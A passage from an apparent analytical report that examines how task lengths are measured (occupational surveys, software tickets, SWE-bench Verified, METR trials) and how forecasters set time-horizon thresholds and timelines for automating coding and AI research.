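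|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% | enters the top 25 |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% | enters |
| Economists | 44% | 88% | enters |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% | leaves |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% | leaves |
| Web administrators | 77% | 60% | leaves |

Nine of the eleven occupations that leave are clerical or customer service jobs. Their exposed tasks, such as updating a record or answering an enquiry, are short, and workers spend most of their time on a few tasks that call for judgement or dealing with people. The analytical jobs that enter often have only one or two exposed tasks, but these are the research, drafting or modelling tasks that take up most of the day. The list of the 25 least exposed occupations stays the same.

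### Leaving length out

Bouquet and Sheffi used the same frequency categories but assumed that all the tasks in an occupation take the same amount of time. They counted "hourly or more" as 2,080 times a year and "yearly or less" as once. Under this assumption, the three largest tasks in an occupation account for about 31% of its work on average, although a typical occupation has 19 tasks.

They defended the assumption by arguing that one task is unlikely to take more than ten times as long as another, while task frequencies differ by a factor of up to 2,080. They also tested it by assuming that every non-routine task takes twice as long as a routine one. The original time shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but only 56% when non-routine tasks were assumed to take five times as long.

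The workers' answers to Mertens and colleagues suggest that a limit of ten is too low. The longest tenth of their assignments take at least fifty times as long as the shortest tenth, though that range covers many occupations. The more serious problem, which Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge, is that rare tasks tend to be long, so a rare task can take as much time in total as a frequent one. A five-minute task done 2,080 times a year takes about 173 hours, and a 160-hour annual audit takes almost as long. Treating the two tasks as equally long would give the audit less than a thousandth of the time. Bouquet and Sheffi's test doesn't address this directly, since it lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor however often people do them.

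Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found almost no relationship between a task's frequency and its share of time. The two rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the average correlation was negative, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day. This counts against Bouquet and Sheffi's assumption, but it isn't an independent test, because the linear programme maximises the gap between the shortest and longest tasks, which tends to assign more of the day to long, rare ones.

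Measured times could settle the disagreement, but most of the available lengths come from language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lengths had a rank correlation of 0.54 with Anthropic's, which were Claude's estimates of how long people would need for the tasks in its conversations. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the researchers chose their 70% cut-off partly to maximize agreement with Anthropic's estimates. Two language models may also share the same mistaken ideas about how long office work takes. The only large set of lengths in hours given by people comes from the workers Mertens and colleagues surveyed, who were estimating assignments written by GPT-5.

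## Task lengths taken from software engineering records

Some software developers log the hours they spend on tasks, and nearly all developers leave a record of the code they change. Forecasters can use these records to find the lengths of actual task instances instead of estimating them from one-line descriptions. However, few of the records include working hours, and those that do cover only part of the job.

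### What software work leaves behind

Most software teams list their work in an issue tracker such as Jira, where each entry, called an issue or ticket, might describe a bug to fix or a feature to add. *An Alternative Issue Tracking Dataset of Public Jira Repositories* (Montgomery, Lüders and Maalej, 2022) describes a collection of 2.7 million issues from 1,822 projects and 32 million changes to them. Elapsed time can be calculated from the dates of changes, but task length can be calculated only if someone logged the hours they worked.

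Usable effort data is much scarcer than issue records. The dataset in *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) has more than 500,000 issues from 44 projects. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a study of how well software can predict effort, used 31,960 of those issues, from 26 projects. Many teams estimate effort in story points, a scale for comparing tickets. Each team sets its own scale, so no single conversion from story points to hours works across teams.

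A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared version, usually after another developer has reviewed them. Both show dates and the number of lines changed, but not the hours worked. For example, the developers in METR's 2025 trial, described below, had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects over five years, or 300 a year. At that rate, someone working on a project full time would have spent nearly seven hours on each commit, while someone contributing one day a week would have spent less than an hour and a half.

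Companies sometimes add up the hours for a whole project, but the total doesn't show whether those hours went into one long piece of work or hundreds of unrelated fixes. According to *An Alternative Software Benchmarking Dataset*, organisations also often struggle to get reliable effort records, and public collections such as ISBSG may lack coverage or charge licence fees.

### Hours that developers logged

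*Evaluation of Context-Aware Language Models and Experts for Effort Estimation* (Alhamed and Storer, 2022) uses two sets of tickets with logged time. One comes from the open-source communities Apache, JBoss and Spring. The other comes from a tourism company, where a team building a web application wrote the time spent in each ticket's title.

| | Open-source tickets | Commercial team's tickets |
|---|---|---|
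| Median | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Mean | 2.3 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Standard deviation | 4.1 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Longest | 44 hours | 26 hours |
| Mean, weighted by hours | 9.8 hours | 13.9 hours |

The last row follows from the mean and the standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution:

mean weighted by hours = mean + (standard deviation)² / mean

The median open-source ticket took an hour, but the average ticket length, weighted by hours logged, was almost ten hours. A lognormal curve with the same median and mean puts 95% of the open-source tickets below eight hours, but only 64% of the hours. For the commercial team, a lognormal curve fitted the same way puts about a third of the hours in tickets shorter than eight hours. That curve predicts longer tickets than the team had, but an exponential curve, which has a much thinner tail, gives almost the same share.

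The commercial data covers only 282 tickets from one team. For the open-source data, Alhamed and Storer give inconsistent counts, 23,184 tickets in one place and 16,979 in another. Their cleaning removed outliers from each project, so if the figures describe the cleaned data, the real tail is longer. The medians of exactly 60 and 240 minutes also suggest that developers logged round numbers.

### Estimated fix times in SWE-bench Verified

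SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from twelve open-source Python projects. An AI system is given the code and the issue text and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. OpenAI paid software developers to check the issues. Following the *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, they also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who "had a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". They chose one of four time ranges for each fix.

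Kwa and colleagues needed a single length for each issue, so they took the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. The table gives these lengths and the number of issues. The issue counts come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* and from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), which also reports the average number of lines that the original developers changed.

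| Annotators' range | Issues | Length assumed by Kwa and colleagues | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 3.9 minutes | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 30 minutes | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 hours | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours | not given |

About 91% of the issues take less than an hour. On these lengths, the remaining 9% contain 43% of the hours.

Kwa and colleagues checked the estimates by having people do six of the issues. Four were from the shortest range and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed length. The other two, from the one-to-four-hour range, took between two and three hours, as expected. Brand and Denain point out that six issues are too few for strong conclusions.

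Underestimating the lengths of only the short tasks distorts the growth rate of time horizons as well as their values. With the annotators' lengths, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. For the more capable o1, the horizons were 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified therefore seemed to double about every 70 days, while those on METR's tasks doubled every 143 days for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the underestimated short tasks caused part of this difference.

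OpenAI's procedure may explain some of the underestimation. OpenAI told annotators to open the pull request that solved the issue before they answered any questions, so they had already seen the solution when they estimated how long the fix would take. Finding the cause of a bug often takes most of the time.

The selection of issues also favours short tasks. The benchmark includes only merged pull requests that changed the project's tests, and annotators then removed unclear issues. Brand and Denain explain that this favours small, isolated bugs, and they cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the issues as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. In a sample for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the original fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 for the tasks in METR's previous post. The 91% figure is therefore weak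 evidence of how much of a software engineer's work consists of tasks shorter than an hour.

### Issues timed in METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real issues in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each issue. Developers reported how much time they spent on the work before another developer reviewed it and how much they spent afterward, and most recorded their screens.

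The issues took two hours on average. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, so if the issues with and without AI allowed were about equally large and hard, the average without AI was roughly 1.8 hours. These are some of the best measurements of software task length because they count working hours, include corrections after review, and separate work done with AI from work done without it.

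However, they don't show how long issues usually are, because Becker and colleagues asked developers to provide issues that would take at most two hours and to split longer ones. The average issue took about two hours, so many must have taken longer than planned. About half of the issues weren't in the project's tracker, and developers listed them separately for the experiment.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a horizon of about one hour. A forecaster comparing that with the length of the issues would have expected the model to complete a good share of them, and might not have expected developers to become slower. METR (2025) suspects that part of the reason for the mismatch is that its horizon tasks are scored automatically, and models do better on work a computer can check. If so, a threshold based on ticket lengths would be too low even if every logged hour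 were accurate.

### Claude's estimates and the check against tickets

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their length estimates with those in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations and asked Claude how many hours a competent professional with the necessary skills, tools and background information would need to do the same work without AI. It then matched each conversation to an O*NET task and took the median estimate for each task. The average was about 1.4 hours.

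In one of two checks, Anthropic reworded the question for 1,800 conversations, and the logarithms of the estimates from different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that Claude's answers are stable across wordings, but they could be consistently wrong.

The other check used 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects. Anthropic had the developers' own estimates and the time they logged, but Claude saw only each ticket's title and description.

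| Estimates by | Rank correlation with logged time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ordered tickets by length nearly as well as the developers did, but it was much worse at estimating how many times longer one ticket was than another. Its correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in log length, compared with nearly half for the developers.

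Claude also overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, so the real spread of task lengths is probably wider than in Anthropic's data. The conversion from instances to hours depends on this spread. For the lognormal curve fitted to the open-source tickets above, the conversion multiplies every quantile by 5.1. If Claude's estimates had half that spread on the log scale, the factor would be only 1.5, and a forecaster using them would badly underestimate how many hours go into long tasks.

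The ticket check is also a limited test of the main method. For the conversations, Anthropic gave Claude a full transcript and asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, but for the tickets it asked for only a number. All the tickets were software tasks, while the conversations included legal, management and teaching work, for which Anthropic had no logged times.

### From lines of code to months of work

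Line counts are available for almost all software, so they are a tempting substitute for hours. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used them to describe a month-long task in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario project. They started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR gave people eight hours to do, and estimated that an excellent solution changes about 250 lines of code in files totalling about 500 lines. They concluded from "very rough data analysis" that both numbers grow in proportion to the time horizon. They wrote that a working month, which is about 20 times as long as eight hours, would mean changing about 10,000 lines in files totalling 20,000.

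Proportional scaling gives half of that:

250 × 20 = 5,000 lines changed
500 × 20 = 10,000 lines in the changed files

Lifland and Jurkovic also mention rough extrapolations that came to about 10,000 lines, so the figure may come from a calculation they don't show. But at 250 lines per eight hours, changing 10,000 lines would take 320 hours, or two working months.

The mistake has little effect on their forecast, because they calculated the time AI needs to reach a month-long horizon from the horizon and its doubling time, without using the line counts. The counts matter for their next milestone, which is changing more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000. They call this a 1x increase in changed lines in one place and a 2x increase in another, and their own figures give 2x. Lifland treated the 2x increase in changed lines and the 25x increase in file size as equivalent to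 a fourfold increase in overall size, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that comes to six months, but he cut it to three because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder.

Starting from 5,000 and 10,000 lines, the increases would be 4x and 50x. If those are equivalent to an eightfold increase, the same reasoning gives nine months, which is then cut to four and a half. The correction adds about six weeks to this step. Lifland's 80% interval for the step is two weeks to 18 months.

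A more important question is whether code size grows in proportion to time, and the evidence that it does is weak. The SWE-bench Verified table gives 28 lines an hour for half-hour issues and 25 for two-hour issues, and RE-Bench gives about 31, so the rate looks steady from half an hour to eight hours. But OpenAI's annotators had seen the fix, and their instructions gave a change of more than 100 lines as an example of the longest time range, so the number of lines probably influenced their time estimates. The eight hours in RE-Bench were a time limit rather than a measured length.

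Code size can also be a misleading guide to how long a single task takes. One of METR's internal tickets required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. A month's work on a large, old codebase might involve far fewer than 5,000 changed lines, because much of the time goes into understanding the code.

### Biases in the records

People decide how large a ticket is. A manager who wants to see progress every few days will split a large feature into many tickets, so the records will contain many short tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a METR ticket that contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it. A maintainer needed 235 minutes for one job and five minutes for the other, which would have been recorded as a single four-hour task without the split.

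Where nobody logged hours, researchers may use the time between opening and closing a ticket. This makes tasks look longer than they are, because developers often work on several tickets at once and wait for reviews.

SWE-bench Verified includes only fixes that developers merged, so it leaves out tasks that people started but abandoned. Difficult tasks are probably more likely to be abandoned, which would make the included tasks shorter on average than the tasks people attempted.

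Some software work is never recorded in a ticket. OpenAI's question to annotators covered understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code, but not deciding whether the change was worth making or reviewing it afterwards. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study counted their own time after review, but not the reviewer's. In Anthropic's study, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If that estimate is right, more than 60% of the job is other work, such as testing, documentation and meetings. Including this work could raise or lower an automation threshold, because many meetings are short but designing a system can take weeks.

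Since AI assistants became common, logged hours also no longer show how long the work takes without AI. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made coding tasks 21% and 56% faster, but in their own trial tasks took 19% longer with AI, so no standard correction would work. Asking developers wouldn't help much, because those in the trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Older records avoid the problem but may describe outdated work. For example, half the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. A trial that forbids AI on randomly chosen tasks gives current unaided times, but it costs much more than downloading tickets.

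### Tickets or whole projects

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit, so independent bug reports are separate tasks even if a manager groups them into one project. But if a project has twenty tickets and each depends on design decisions made in earlier ones, the project is closer to a single long task. The tracker would still show twenty short tasks, because someone had already done the work of dividing the project. Tickets are therefore a reasonable unit for maintenance, while whole projects are better for building something new.

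The choice greatly affects the threshold. The table uses a hard cut-off. The ticket lengths come from Alhamed and Storer's figures, with a lognormal curve for the open-source tickets. The project lengths are guesses by Lifland and Jurkovic, who put the low end of difficult coding projects at about a month and very difficult ones at about six months.

| What AI should be able to do | Horizon needed |
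|---|---|
| 80% of open-source tickets | about 3 hours |
| 80% of the hours in open-source tickets | about 15 hours |
| All of the commercial team's tickets | 26 hours |
| A month-long project | 167 hours |
| A six-month project | 1,000 hours |

The horizon must double 5.8 times to go from 3 hours to 167, which would take about 17 months at the pace METR has measured since 2024 and more than three years at the older, slower pace. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, has already passed both open-source ticket thresholds. Those thresholds are probably too low on METR's scale, though, because people who knew the code logged the ticket hours, while METR times people new to the code, who can take several times as long.

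## The thresholds forecasters have set and how they justified them

Estimates based on recorded tickets and guessed project lengths put the horizon AI needs for software work anywhere between three and 1,000 hours. In most published forecasts, the forecaster instead imagines an AI that could replace programmers and estimates how long a task it would have to handle. These thresholds range from a few days to ten years of work, and almost none are based on a list of tasks and their lengths.

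### A few days to a month

METR's threshold is one working month, or 167 hours, at its usual 50% success rate. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the AI 2027 scenario), quotes METR's two reasons. The first comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who describes a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month of working time for the task. Such a system would beat people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees finish onboarding and become useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn about a company as a new employee does, then do work that depends on that knowledge.

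Neither reason is about how long the tasks in a job are. Someone in customer support might need a month to learn the product and then spend years answering fifteen-minute calls. Ngo's definition is also stricter than METR's measure, because an AI with a one-month 50% horizon would fail half of all month-long tasks. METR had almost no month-long tasks to test. It later wrote that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so the threshold was about twenty times longer than most of the tasks tested.

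Others reach similar figures by thinking about jobs in general. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, says that most jobs need little planning beyond a month, and Benjamin Todd bases his figure on projects that take several weeks. But how far ahead someone plans is different from how long a task takes. A shop manager who orders Christmas stock in July is planning five months ahead, but placing the order may take an afternoon. An engineer can spend six months on one system and never plan more than three weeks ahead.

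OpenAI chose a much shorter length for a more modest milestone. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set its research priorities. OpenAI estimated that agents failed most research tasks of four to eight hours in October, so the milestone can't mean that they usually finish multi-day tasks alone. An assistant can be useful at task lengths where it often fails, because someone is there to notice the failure and restart the work.

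### The superhuman coder

In the AI 2027 timelines forecast of April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times faster. It must also use little enough computing power that the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers on 5% of its total. Writing the code for an experiment counts as coding, but choosing the experiment doesn't. They add the time needed to reach the required speed and efficiency separately, so they use the horizon only to judge whether the AI can do the tasks.

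Lifland estimates the threshold at six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. The AI must succeed 80% of the time on real work tasks that take the best people that long under strong incentives. He argues that an AI that fairly consistently does six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that less than a week seems highly unlikely to be enough.

The interval matters more than it may seem. Lifland uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval. With 40 hours in a working week and 2,000 in a working year, that gives

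√(40 × 24,000) ≈ 980 hours

which is about six months. Anyone who kept the one-week lower end but thought 48 years a better upper end than 12 would get a median of a year, without having changed their mind about any actual project.

Lifland's 80% success rate is a compromise. He thinks an AI with the same mix of strengths as the best engineers would need a success rate somewhat below 50%, because METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, and people exactly as good as its baseliners would often take longer than that average or fail. But AI systems are much more uneven in ability than people, and he would have required 90% or more for the systems of 2025. He expects a superhuman coder to be less uneven, so he chose 80%.

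Jurkovic sets his threshold directly in METR's terms, at 1.5 months with an interval of 16 to 4,000 hours. He notes that METR's human baseliners, scored the same way as the models, have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon reaches that length. He considers ten years a sensible upper limit. A one-month horizon on METR's measure would probably let AI automate large parts of AI research, with a little help from human colleagues.

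The 90-minute figure is a poor guide to what people can do. AI Futures Project attributes it to people's reluctance to spend a very long time on artificial tasks for limited pay. Models have since passed 90 minutes, with o3 reaching two hours on METR's measure in 2025, yet AI companies still employed programmers in late 2026. That doesn't refute Jurkovic, who called a 90-minute threshold only a possibility and set his median far higher.

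### Converting real work into METR's hours

Lifland's six-month requirement refers to real work, but he wanted to extrapolate METR's trend, so he converted the requirement into a horizon on a hypothetical longer version of METR's task suite. He got ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end allows for the possibility that METR's tasks are so much easier than real work of the same length that a 1,200-year horizon on them amounts to a few months in a job.

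He gives these reasons for raising the requirement:

- Real work has difficulties that METR's tasks lack. Lifland's guess is that the most important is poor feedback, where nothing tells the worker whether the result is right.
- METR timed competent people who were not the very best, were not always experts in the task, and were new to the code. Such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on METR's tickets, though Lifland expects familiarity to matter less on long tasks, which leave time to learn.

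He also gives a reason for lowering it, which is that some METR tasks may be harder than their real counterparts, for example because the automatic scoring is unrealistically strict.

Going from 1,000 hours to 20,000 multiplies the requirement by 20. Lifland doesn't give a range for this factor, but his two intervals imply one if his uncertainty about the conversion is independent of his uncertainty about real work. On a log scale the variances then add:

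standard deviation for real work: ln(24,000 / 980) / 1.28 ≈ 2.50
standard deviation on METR's suite: ln(2,400,000 / 20,000) / 1.28 ≈ 3.74
standard deviation of the conversion: √(3.74² − 2.50²) ≈ 2.78

The 80% interval for the factor therefore runs from about 0.6, where an hour on METR's suite is harder than an hour in the job, to about 700, where a working month on the suite is equivalent to about 15 minutes of real work.

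Newer evidence gives some support to the middle of that range, but it also suggests that no single factor fits every kind of work. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with company data implies dividing METR's horizons by 27 for work at Google and by 15 for work at OpenAI. In the other direction, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts 50% horizons on easily checked software tasks at around 20 times those on METR's suite, where its author had expected about four times. On these figures, an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to about 160 hours of easily checked programming and to roughly 20 or 30 minutes of ordinary company work. The comparisons use different success rates and different models, so the figures are only rough, but the difference between the two kinds of work is far too large for that to explain.

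Lifland himself preferred a method that avoids the conversion. It starts with an AI that can do month-long coding projects when given clear instructions and tests to check its work, then adds time for each difficulty of real work that those projects lack. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates. The table gives the medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace, leaving out speed and cost.

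| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague goals without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 17.6 | 10.6 | 48.4 |

At the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland used, a one-month horizon would grow to about 15 months in 17.6 months. That is an eighth of the ten-year threshold implied by Lifland's other method, though the real difference is smaller, because adding up medians understates the median of the total when the distributions are this skewed. FutureSearch's sum is nearly three times Lifland's. About 40% of that gap, the largest part, comes from vague goals and missing feedback, which FutureSearch's forecasters expected to be a much bigger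 obstacle than Lifland did.

### How much of this rests on recorded task lengths

Lifland and Jurkovic's reasons include two measurements of people at work, both from METR: how slowly newcomers complete its tickets and the 90-minute human horizon. Neither is the length of a task at an AI company. They justify the one-month starting point of their step-by-step method by writing that a month "feels roughly right" for the low end of difficult coding projects. AI Futures Project writes that "nobody really knows" what horizon AI needs to match human coders, and that forecasters who are made to guess usually say months.

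Recorded task lengths could at least provide a check on these thresholds. If the lengths of Alhamed and Storer's open-source tickets follow the lognormal curve fitted earlier, half the hours went into tickets shorter than about five hours. An AI that replaced the developers would have to cover nearly all the hours, say 99%. METR's success curve falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the AI would fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon. With β = 1, covering 99% of the hours takes a 50% horizon of about 1,160 hours, or seven working months. The corresponding 80% horizon is about 290 hours, which lies between Jurkovic's six weeks and Lifland's six months.

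The agreement is partly luck. No ticket in that dataset took longer than 44 hours, so the seven months come almost entirely from requiring 99% success and assuming that the success curve keeps the same gentle slope. With a steeper curve (β = 2), 99% success on the same tickets requires a 50% horizon of only about 220 hours, a fifth as long. Ticket hours would also need converting into METR's hours, which is as uncertain here as in the previous calculation.

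A threshold of many months or even years therefore doesn't require programmers to work on tasks that long. It can follow from short tasks if AI's success rate falls gradually with task length and AI must complete nearly all of the tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic don't argue this way, but this is probably the best argument for thresholds as long as theirs.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company building artificial general intelligence. Automated Coders running on 5% of the company's computing power, without any human coders, would get as much done as the human coders would without any AI. The group later described the same threshold as the point at which the company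 would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This is a lower threshold than the superhuman coder, since it doesn't require 30 times the speed. It is also less closely tied to task length, because the definition compares total output. A company might accept an AI that fails at the longest projects if it does everything else cheaply enough to compensate. Whether that is possible depends on whether the rest of the work can go ahead without those projects.

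The model extrapolates METR's trend, adjusting for growth in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research, but the forecaster still has to guess which 80% horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wrote in the December post that he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, and that he didn't know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

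In April 2026, he cut the requirement from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This lowers the threshold by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he adopted in the same update. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because of the faster doubling time and newly measured models.

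The inference behind the cut is sensible. If a model with a horizon of about 12 hours is already more useful to programmers than expected, less progress is probably needed to replace them. But the evidence is an impression of one model's usefulness. The update doesn't explain why that impression justifies a factor of three rather than two or ten, and it gives no information about how long programmers' tasks are.

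By August the group doubted the whole approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo had explained in December why none might. Suppose a horizon of X means that a company should use the AI for tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for tasks much longer than X. An AI that beats people at every length then has no finite horizon, so a horizon that doubles at a steady pace never reaches that level.

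### What the choice of threshold costs in time

A ten-year threshold is 120 times as long as a one-month threshold, a difference of 6.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles steadily, choosing the longer threshold delays the forecast by about 28 months with a doubling time of four months, and by about 48 months with a doubling time of seven.

| 80% horizon required | Hours | Doublings beyond one month | Extra months at 4 months per doubling | Extra months at 7 months per doubling |
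|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 1.5 months | 250 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Kokotajlo from April 2026, 1 year | 2,000 | 3.6 | 14 | 25 |
| Kokotajlo before April 2026, 3 years | 6,000 | 5.2 | 21 | 36 |
| Lifland, 10 years | 20,000 | 6.9 | 28 | 48 |
| Upper end of Lifland's interval, 1,200 years | 2,400,000 | 13.8 | 55 | 97 |

METR's one-month threshold doesn't belong in this table because it is a 50% horizon. An 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so moving from METR's threshold to Lifland's takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings. That brings the total difference between them to about three years at the faster pace and more than five at the slower one.

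Yet Lifland and Jurkovic, whose thresholds differ by a factor of 80, both got 2027 as their median date when they extrapolated METR's trend in April 2025. This is partly because they gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

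They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the doubling time stayed constant, an AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months, so the gap would shrink from 28 months to 8. In that case the horizon would pass 1,200 years after 41 months and become infinite after 45, so raising the requirement from ten years to a thousand would add only about four months.

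The threshold therefore matters a great deal to someone who expects steady exponential growth, and much less to someone who expects superexponential growth. The main disagreement is then about the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo reported in December that changing only his trend, from superexponential to exponential, pushed his forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034.

### Forecasting without a required horizon

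METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* does not use a required horizon. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time horizon paper, published this model in February 2026 as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. He objected that the AI Futures Model depended far too heavily on time horizons. Its parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine that parameter.

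Kwa instead models the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, as a function of "effective compute". This is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is

f = σ(v · (log E − log E½))

Here f is the automated share, E is effective compute, and E½ is the level of E at which AI can do half the tasks. The curve of f has the same S shape as METR's success curve. The parameter v sets how quickly the automated share rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so that multiple is between 4.5 and 67. He puts the automated share in January 2026 between 25% and 50%.

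A rough calculation with the middle of each range shows how the model produces a date. Kwa assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With 1/v = 2.85, each year adds ln(13) / 2.85 = 0.9 to the log odds of automation. The log odds have to rise from −0.5 (a 37.5% share) to 4.6 (a 99% share), which takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. Kwa's simulations also include AI speeding up research, ideas getting harder to find, and slower growth in computing power and staff after 2029. Their median is 2032.

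The automated share never reaches 100% in Kwa's model, a deliberately conservative assumption, so the model gives no date for full automation. Kwa reports the date for 99%, but the same rough calculation puts 99.9% about two and a half years later. The AI Futures Model allows automation to pass 100%, and some such assumption is necessary for an Automated Coder ever to arrive.

Dropping the horizon removes one guess, but others remain. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. One way he suggests to estimate v is to guess the distribution of tasks and use time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between real and benchmark horizons. That would bring back the questions about task lengths and about converting METR's hours.

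If horizons double every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes a horizon between 3 and 30 times longer. Applying a success curve with β = 1 to the hours in the open-source tickets gives a first estimate of about 3.6 times, near the fast end of that range. But tasks at an AI company differ in much more than length, and that extra variety would make the same increase in automation take more progress.

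Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made a similar change in August, though they kept the horizon as one of three methods. Their favourite is now coding uplift, which means how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Their simple version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives:

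log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The final threshold affects the date much less here than it does with horizons. Requiring an uplift of 32, the full model's figure, would add only three and a half months. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 lies between the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey and the 1.04 that he treats as roughly a lower limit. The 1.04 is based on a METR study that probably underestimates the uplift. Starting from 1.04 would delay the Automated Coder by almost two years.

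AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that its three methods, which use horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Forecasts have since relied even less on task lengths. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mainly because of this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The simple extrapolations behind the forecast use the quality of AI's research judgement, reported speed-ups and the share of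 research tasks that AI handles at Anthropic, and don't depend on a required horizon. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

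## Whether AI success falls steadily as work gets longer

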